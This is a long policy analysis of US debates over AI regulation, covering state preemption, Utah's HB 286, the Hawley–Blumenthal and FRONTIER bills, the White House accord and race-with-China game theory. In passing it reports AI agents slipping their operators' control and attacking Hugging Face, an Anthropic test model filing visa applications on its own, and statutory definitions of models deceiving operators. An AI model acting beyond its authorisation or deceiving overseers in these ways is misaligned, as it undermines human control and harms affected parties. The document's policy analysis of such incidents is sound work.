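The opposing principle is that the United States is one market. The framers gave Congress power over interstate commerce after the states had put up barriers to one another's trade. A developer does not usually train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can set the terms for everyone. A conservative in Texas may reasonably object to legislators in Sacramento, whom he can't vote out, shaping the software he uses. California's experiment would also fail Brandeis's condition in that case, since it would not be "without risk to the rest of the country."

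How serious the conflict between state laws is depends on the rule. A developer can publish one safety plan that satisfies several states, and a report filed in California does not harm Texans. Rules about how a product must work are more likely to clash. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), cited to the December panel laws that require websites to verify ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. He said the costs are heaviest for small businesses, some of which may withdraw from states with difficult rules. A federal floor would not solve this problem, because two states could exceed it in incompatible ways.

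The Constitution alone doesn't settle the argument in favor of a national market. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight pens, although most of the farmers affected were in other states. If Congress wants AI companies to follow a single rule, it will probably have to pass a law.

Fiefia's position is also hard to reconcile with his own bill. According to Keith, he told the panel that states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Yet his bill would have made developers plan for catastrophic risks. He can answer that Utah had to act because Congress had not, but that defends a state law only until a good federal one exists.

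### How libertarians divide

Libertarians dislike both fifty sets of rules and one powerful federal rule-maker. In a 1939 essay on federations, Friedrich Hayek argued that a federal government should be able to stop member states from interfering with trade without necessarily gaining the power to regulate in their place. The 2025 moratorium, which Thierer supported, closely resembled that arrangement.

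Other people who distrust government prefer to keep power with the states. A company can refuse to do business in a state with bad laws, but it can't easily escape a bad federal law, and Congress rarely repeals one. Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee, two of the Republicans most suspicious of federal power, both voted to strike the moratorium, but nearly every other senator did too, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on preemption. However, Lee has since sponsored the GUARD Act, which would let states set stricter rules than Congress does to protect children from chatbots.

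Even libertarians who want preemption differ over how to get it. At a discussion in May 2026, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute stressed that the authority to preempt belongs to Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, added that preemption gets harder as more states pass laws. In June, Jung argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that the administration would need Democrats' support. Winning that support would mean concessions such as the FRONTIER Act's federal audits and emergency powers over models, which a libertarian might consider worse than the patchwork.

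### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the industry group CCIA, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, would be extra tax revenue rather than lower spending. Wagener expects this revenue because businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive.

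The estimate therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption. Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of what the country produces, so $561 billion in revenue would require additional output of about

$561 billion ÷ 0.17 = $3.3 trillion.

That is nearly 1 percent of likely US output over the decade. An effect of that size is possible if AI transforms the economy and state laws seriously obstruct it. But if the laws slowed adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, the extra revenue would fall to about $280 billion, and if they didn't affect how fast companies adopted AI, there would be almost no extra revenue.

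The estimate did not come from an independent economist, and it would be a poor guide to the FRONTIER Act even if it were right. Wagener estimated the effect of broad preemption, while Section 9(b) would displace only duties concerning catastrophic risk and safety incidents. Those duties fall on developers and barely affect a dentist or a trucking firm deciding whether to buy an AI product. The estimate also covers only federal revenue, not the harm that state laws prevent, and legislators would need to know both to judge whether a particular law was worth its cost.

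### Utah's HB 286

Fiefia's AI Transparency Act, HB 286, is an example of a state AI bill that had Republicans on both sides. Fiefia is a former sales manager at Google. His bill would have covered developers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year.

The bill would have required all of these large developers to publish the plan on severe dangers, but only those running a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that children could foreseeably reach would have needed the child protection plan. Developers would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and employees who exposed problems would have gained a right to sue. The bill did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

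A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the state senate's Republican majority leader, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), while Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts can be true, since sponsors often withdraw bills that leaders won't bring to a vote.

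Neither account gives Fiefia's reason, so it is uncertain how much responsibility the White House bears. The timing and the choice of recipient suggest that it bears a large share. A majority leader strongly influences which bills reach a vote, and a Republican leader has little to gain from a public fight with a Republican president. Some Utah senators may have had their own doubts, but the White House did not need a court ruling, an act of Congress or the broadband money to stop the bill.

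The federal proposals would treat the parts of HB 286 differently.

| Part of HB 286 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's proposed floor |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Barred | Allowed if more protective than federal law |
| Incident reports within 15 days | Barred | Allowed if more protective than federal law |
| Child protection plan | Allowed | Allowed |
| Whistleblowers' right to sue | Probably allowed, since it is outside the three barred areas | Probably allowed |

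Fiefia could have kept the child protections, the most popular part of his bill, by dropping the public safety plan and the incident reports. Trump's executive order had spared child safety laws, and the administration might have found a bill limited to children harder to oppose. Combining the two causes gave parents a reason to support rules on frontier models, but it also put the child protections at risk because the White House objected to those rules.

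On June 23, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, even though the White House had condemned his bill. Many things besides AI can decide a local primary, but Republican legislators elsewhere will have noticed that he won by almost 40 points. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. He opposes a three-year federal freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", an objection that applies even more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's original clause, which had no end date.

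## The dispute over federal testing and approval of AI models

Fiefia's bill would not have let any official keep a model off the market, the power the Humans First letter asked Trump to take. Three federal texts address that question more directly. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers give the Department of Energy access to their models. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private examiners but lets the Commerce Department stop a model in an emergency. The accord that Trump signed with technology executives on September 29, 2026, lets the companies decide whether to release their models.

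The table describes the two bills as their sponsors introduced them.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers above the same threshold, with more duties for bigger companies | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
| What they must disclose | Code, training data and the model itself, if the Energy Department asks | Reports on new models, safety plans and audit results to the public; incidents to the Commerce Department | Findings to a committee of the company's own board |
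| Who tests | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Developers and private examiners | The company and an auditor it hires |
| Who can stop a release | No one, if the developer cooperates | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The company |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | None |
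| Position in early December 2026 | In a Senate committee | In House committees, while Trahan rewrites it | In effect, with first deadlines on December 31 |

### What the Energy Department could do

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress on September 29, 2025. A developer's duties under the bill would begin when it takes steps to start training a model, so they would also apply to models it never releases. The developer would have to join a federal testing program and hand over whatever the program needed, which could include the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. A developer that refused could not release the model, even for free.

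Besides checking whether a model could help with weapons, officials would estimate the chance of an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, deception of the model's operators, threats to infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Hawley cares a great deal about jobs, but it is hard to see how a test could measure a model's effect on them. The definition of loss of control is also broad. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, as ordinary software does when it has a bug.

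Yet the department would have no express power to reject a model. The program must "offer" testing and give the developer a report on the risks it finds. The ban on release applies only to developers that don't participate or don't hand over materials, so a company could apparently learn that its model would help a terrorist and still release it. The signers of the Humans First letter wanted much more.

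In practice, officials would have some leverage, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and no limit on how often the department can ask for more material. A hostile official might keep a developer out of compliance for months. *Review* (2025), from the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would surely grow into active regulation. The text partly supports that prediction, because the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan within 360 days recommending, among other things, licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. The bill provides no new money, which makes slow tests more likely. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

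Libertarians have more reason to worry about the weights. Dean Ball fears that security officials will try to keep the best models for themselves, and under this bill one department could hold a copy of every frontier model in the country. The department could request only what the testing program needed, but the bill doesn't restrict how else the government could use the copies or set rules for protecting them from theft. Congress could add both provisions without changing the rest of the bill.

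### The claim about nationalization

According to Reason's survey of AI legislation, the bill would let the Energy Department "nationalize the technology" if the department decided that adverse scenarios were likely enough.

The bill does not give the department the power to take over a company. Section 5(b)(8) only requires the program to "develop proposed options" for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law before the government could nationalize a company, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

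Reason also gets the trigger wrong, since the clause concerns superintelligence, not the longer list of adverse incidents. But the bill, sponsored by a Republican senator, does mention nationalization. It would have federal officials plan for public ownership of AI, and existing plans are easier to adopt in a crisis. Libertarians can object to this planning without claiming that the bill authorizes a seizure.

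### Examiners and an emergency brake

The U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) depends much less on government testers. It sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

- Every developer of a frontier model would publish a report on each new model's abilities, intended uses and risks, and would tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it.
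- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a federally licensed examiner, called an independent verification organization, with access to their unredacted records at any time.

Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, distinguishes the auditor, who checks whether a company follows its own plan, from the licensed organization, which judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough.

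The bill counts a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test resembles the benefit-cost analysis that Adam Thierer once said could justify restraint, and it has the same difficulty, which is that competent examiners can disagree widely about the risk and no test settles the question. An examiner who thought a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have to count 8,000 expected deaths against it, while another who saw no such chance would count none.

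The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An examiner that found such a risk to be imminent would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's release, its development or the company's own use of it. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, so the secretary could keep a suspension in place for about four and a half months before having to justify it again. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

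Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, because it lost control of its agents. An emergency order would have been less likely, since the secretary would have had to find that the agents were about to do damage on a far larger scale than they did.

The act's emergency section should appeal to libertarians. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2026, the administration held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI with few published rules. Under the act, officials who feared a catastrophe would have to put their reasons in writing, meet a deadline and defend the order before a judge. They might still avoid these requirements by giving a different reason, such as export controls, which they used against Anthropic.

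The bill also has weaknesses that should bother people who want strong rules. The official in charge could raise the computing-power and spending thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to act again if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026) criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office that would run the system. That office would have only 180 days to write three sets of regulations, including those for licensing examiners.

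### The accord and its deadlines

The White House accord lists four things for the companies to do, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them in full. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

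Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method. They plan to meet to develop standards. The accord places no obligations on companies that did not sign it. A board committee could tell management to hold back a model, but directors answer to shareholders, who may profit from a quick release.

Even so, Trump and the executives agreed in the accord that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Supporters of legislation can cite this sentence, and a Republican who proposes mandatory audits can now point out that the president signed it.

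Administration officials met the companies on December 3 to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to set minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards are due. That may not matter much if the first audits take a while, but it shows that the companies still have to work out much of the accord.

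### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. He prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered federal agencies to use the term where the law allows. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the group. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

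The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day review that will end in mid-February. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The work may go to the president's science and technology council, which David Sacks co-chairs and which includes Marc Andreessen.

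The group's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael will build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). The members discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting, so it is unclear what they could do to a company that reported late, beyond what existing law allows.

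Clayton rejects a pause and has said that existing consumer protection and product liability statutes can deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compares AI to aviation, where the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." That comparison supports the Humans First signatories' proposal better than his own, because the government promoted aviation safety partly by requiring approval. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify the design of an airliner before the plane carries passengers, which is why the signatories cited aircraft.

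### Who should hold the veto

Populists fear unaccountable companies, and libertarians fear a state that can veto AI. Neither group can simply side with whichever it fears less, because both also fear that companies and the state will combine. Several events in 2026 gave them reason to.

Public ownership is the clearest example. The public stake in AI companies that Trump floated in June would answer the populist complaint about who gets the profits, but it would also create the conflict of interest that Huddleston and DeHaven warn about. Suppose that the government owned a tenth of a company worth $800 billion, and that officials were considering a safety order that would reduce the company's value by a fifth. The order would cost the Treasury

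0.1 × 0.2 × $800 billion = $16 billion.

An official might still issue it, but he would have to explain the loss to a president who had boasted about the investment. If the government held non-voting shares, or paid the dividends directly to citizens, it would have less control over the company but the same reason to protect its value. A populist who distrusts both Silicon Valley and Washington should probably prefer to tax the profits.

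Officials can also pressure developers through procurement, as the Pentagon did when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A law that let officials block a developer's models would give them another way to threaten it. The dispute is awkward for populists. Anthropic, an unelected company, was telling an elected government how it could use a product, which is close to what Steve Bannon complains about, but it was trying to prevent the surveillance of ordinary citizens.

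Michael, who started that dispute, is now building the system that Anthropic is supposed to use to report its failures. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon may hesitate to send him evidence against itself. Aviation handles this better because pilots report many of their mistakes to NASA, which cannot take away their licenses. AI companies could similarly report to an office that cannot award or cancel contracts.

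The secrecy of the administration's own framework for reviewing frontier models also worried people outside the largest companies. In early August officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to clear up confusion about federal reviews, but did not publish the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported complaints from smaller laboratories. A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to giving the government priority access to frontier models through a confidential process. Unless the rules are published, small developers can't follow them and voters can't tell whether officials are restraining the large companies or favoring them.

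The relationship between officials and the industry can be even closer. According to Lau and colleagues, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the company's directors in November to bring him back, and they did. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about one of its customers. The investigation does not establish that they did, but Lutnick would hold the FRONTIER Act's emergency power if it became law while he was in office.

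All of this counts against both a simple federal veto and leaving the decision to private conversations between companies and the White House, which is largely how the accord works. The FRONTIER Act does better because its orders would expire, judges could review them, and state attorneys general could sue developers that broke the rules on reports and examinations. A president friendly with a company could decline to issue an emergency order, but he could not easily stop Texas or California from enforcing those rules.

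### The Republican middle

In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. They wrote that AI agents' attacks on public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." They did not get a quick vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and that he did not want Congress to "smother American innovation". The bill was in the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, called for more regulation that month, but that did not commit him to Hawley's version.

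Johnson's position is common in the party's pro-business middle, but some Republicans outside the populist camp have backed binding rules. Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana joined Obernolte in introducing the FRONTIER Act, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte defends the bill as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road" while concentrating on the largest of them. By November 18 the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, Crowell & Moring noted.

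Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, supports a narrower rule. He and the Democrat Ted Lieu would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that lets a person shut a system down. In November Moran became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose more than two dozen House members plan to help Congress investigate AI malfunctions.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's draft bill also shows that the Hawley–Blumenthal design has support beyond its sponsors. The contents list from her office includes an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and an "obligation to participate", under nearly the same headings as their bill. Unlike Hawley, she combines the program with a section that would preempt state laws. Republicans who want one national standard may accept federal testing in exchange.

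Support from a few Republicans will matter less if Trump uses his veto. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, notes that an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat in the next Congress voted for a bill, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a strong bill would struggle to get that many votes, but he sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches could. He favors strict AI rules, so his count may be optimistic.

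### Where the documents overlap

Testing for weapons risks has the widest stated support. The AI Action Plan called for it in 2025, the accord covers biological and chemical threats, and both bills deal with weapons. Even Ball supports rules against catastrophic misuse.

Conservatives and libertarians disagree about whether testing should be mandatory and what should happen when a model does badly. Sacks and Ball oppose requiring federal approval, and James Pethokoukis and Thierer object even to informal federal reviews. Trump has accepted only voluntary testing. The Humans First letter, by contrast, calls for letting the government refuse approval. The FRONTIER Act falls between these positions because a model could normally go on sale without approval, but the government could stop it in an emergency.

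Incident reporting is also popular, though the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not require companies to report incidents that have already happened. The bill defines an adverse AI incident at length but uses the term for what testers should look for. The FRONTIER Act would require reports, and Trahan wants to expand that duty in her rewrite. The Super Intelligence Force also wants reports, but the system it has described so far includes no new legal requirement.

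Most of the resistance on the right is to a legal duty to report such incidents, or to having fifty states each impose their own. Few people on the right argue that companies should keep the incidents secret. Even Tosin Akintola, who opposes a larger federal role, criticized OpenAI's slow disclosure of the Medicare breach. The White House opposed Utah's HB 286, which included a reporting duty, but it objected to the whole bill.

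Whistleblower protection has Republican sponsors but appears in none of the three federal texts. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with Hawley and Blackburn among his co-sponsors, and Obernolte backed a House version. The idea suits both populists and libertarians fairly well because it lets employees expose a danger without waiting for a regulator to find it, and it doesn't require companies to get permission to build.

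The closest the right has come to opposing whistleblower protections is the White House's campaign against HB 286, which included them. But the White House objected to the whole bill, which is weak evidence of what it thinks about those protections. Companies have more obvious reasons to resist them, since an employee who can sue may reveal trade secrets or bring a false complaint. Congress could limit that danger by protecting only reports to designated officials, but employees would then need to trust those officials, including the ones who work closely with their employer.

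## Whether competition with China rules out safety regulation

House Speaker Mike Johnson's main objection to federal action on AI is that the United States would fall behind China, whatever the details of the bill. On September 13, 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Two days later he told reporters that AI companies could regulate themselves, and that if Congress halted development the country would lose its edge, with serious consequences "for every American family". He also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), but expected Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to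 "make commitments to one another" at their meeting later that month.

Others have used the same argument against much milder measures. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and a trade association leader who defended the ten-year ban on state AI laws as "important in the race against China".

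### Three premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises.

1. Safety rules slow American AI companies.
2. If American companies slow down, the United States gives up its lead to China.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that the rules reduce.

Anyone who accepts all three premises should oppose the rules, but the premises have to be true of each particular rule. Johnson was talking about a moratorium, which would stop development outright. To use his argument against incident reporting, someone would have to show that filing reports could cause the country to lose its lead.

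Johnson's own position is less absolute than the argument. Like David Sacks, he didn't object to a voluntary slowdown, and he told CNN that national security had to be balanced against making sure the models were safe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, said when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not fully share human goals).

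### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

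The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each will settle on a safety level of

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or on complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its own choice.

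If *μ* is 1, two teams with maximum enmity will each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, both will choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Disaster is more likely when all the teams know one another's capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. The most capable team then always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by their enmity, so a team with a large lead can take more precautions, while one with a rival just behind it will take almost none.

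The model leaves out a great deal, including the possibility of more than one finish line and of agreements between teams. But it helps explain why the number of competitors matters, and several of the competitors in AI are American. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Although Congress can't bind Chinese developers, a law that bound all the American ones at once would reduce the pressure they put on one another to skip precautions.

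### Two countries, two choices

A simpler game, with numbers invented for illustration, isolates the rivalry between the two countries. The United States and China each choose to be careful or fast. Being first is worth 100 to a country, and seeing its rival come first is worth 0. A catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 100, whichever country causes it. The chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent if both are careful, 10 percent if one is fast and 20 percent if both are. A country that goes fast alone has a 90 percent chance of winning the race. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance.

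If both are careful, each can expect

0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 47.

A country that goes fast alone can expect

0.90 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.10 × 100 = 71.

The same method gives the other results.

| | China is careful | China is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 47 each | United States −1, China 71 |
| **United States is fast** | United States 71, China −1 | 20 each |

The United States does better by going fast whatever China does. Its payoff is 71 rather than 47 if China is careful, and 20 rather than -1 if China goes fast. China faces the same choice, so both countries go fast and get 20, when they could have had 47 if both had been careful, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

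With these payoffs, Johnson is right that the United States should not slow down alone. But the race has raised the chance of catastrophe from 2 to 20 percent, and each country would gain 27 points from a reliable agreement to be careful. The agreement would need a way to detect cheating, because a country that secretly went fast would get 71 points.

### When caution becomes the better choice

The result depends on numbers that people on the right disagree about. The next table gives the American payoff under the original assumptions and after three separate changes, each applied to both countries.

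| | Original | Catastrophe costs 500 | Rival's win is worth 70 | Lone fast country wins 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47 | 39 | 81 | 47 |
| Only the United States fast | 71 | 31 | 77 | 44 |
| Only the United States careful | −1 | −41 | 56 | 26 |
| Both fast | 20 | −60 | 48 | 20 |

After any of these changes, being careful is better for the United States whatever China does.

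Raising the harm of a catastrophe to 500 means that leaders have come to see one as far worse than losing the race. They can reach that view without trusting China. An American president who held it would be careful even if China were not, because the payoff would be −41 with caution and −60 without it. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is that bad, joining the race only makes one more likely, though a hawk may call restraint unilateral disarmament. The president would still badly want China to slow down too, since the payoff would then rise to 39.

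Valuing a Chinese victory at 70 means that Americans would dislike it but could live with it. They might expect to catch up soon, or think that nuclear deterrence would still protect them. Arbel and Tokson note that many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems aren't networked, so even very advanced AI might not be able to disable them. Defenses that limit what China could do with a lead in AI would therefore make caution safer, and a hawk could accept them more easily than a promise from Beijing.

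The last change is to use safety rules that slow a country down only a little. Going fast alone then gives a country only a small advantage, which isn't worth the extra danger. In this game, going fast alone stops being worthwhile when the lone fast country's chance of winning falls below about 63 percent. Rules that barely slow a country down because they do very little would not have this effect, since they would not reduce the danger.

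Treating a catastrophe as worse, or a rival's win as less bad, lowers what Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity, which is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and a catastrophe. Enmity is one half in the original game. If it falls below one fifth, both countries should be careful. People who disagree about the third premise largely disagree about the size of this fraction, which nobody can measure.

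### What safety rules cost

A safety rule can cost a company money or time. In a race, lost time matters more.

The largest developers can probably afford to comply with the FRONTIER Act. If a company hired 200 people solely to handle the act's reports, audits and examinations, at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $100 million a year. The act's heaviest duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so this would be at most 3 percent of such a company's average annual AI spending. The actual cost is uncertain, but it would have to be many times higher to decide the competition with China.

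Delay is a more serious problem for rules that require approval. Anthropic's suspension of two models lasted several weeks, and an approval system without deadlines could hold a model back for longer. Engineers can train the next model while officials examine the last one, but the company loses sales during the delay, and its later research may suffer if it was relying on that revenue.

A delayed release can also slow China down. Chinese developers train their own models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, and they can't do this until they have access to the American model. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's account of campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Rules that made American developers guard their models against theft would protect the American lead more directly.

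Fights over data centers may slow the United States more than safety rules do. A free-market column on Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of American projects in the first half of 2026. In August, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused approvals for large data centers to connect to the power grid. The column argues convincingly that freezing construction would hurt American companies, but a company can obey a testing rule without canceling construction.

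### How large the American lead is

Estimates of America's lead over China in AI range from a few weeks to about eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had examined. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026), while DeepSeek's own results suggested two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a private test of translating software tools between programming languages,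 they scored 44 and 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked them to make the Chinese model look bad.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing the visible parts of websites and apps. Ryan Fedasiuk of the hawkish American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at hacking, which matters more for national security than website and app design (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

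The United States has a clearer advantage in computing power. The Freedom Bunker column says 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. It argues that the rate of addition matters more than the existing stock, and that this rate is likely to favor China. But by its own figures, the American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

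If the United States leads China by seven months, a six-week review would use up about a fifth of that lead, but only if it delayed development as long as it delayed the release. A one-year moratorium would eliminate the lead if China kept developing. If the lead is only a few weeks, even a short delay could eliminate it. In that case, though, China has nearly caught up while American developers faced almost no binding federal safety rules, so the absence of such rules has not been enough to preserve the lead.

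### Whether China is in the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has criticized race rhetoric for almost a decade. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one, and looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. He has since argued that the usual American story is wrong about China.

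Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made it a national priority. They wanted AI to spread through the economy and help the country move beyond low-cost exports. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI, and it has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would require.

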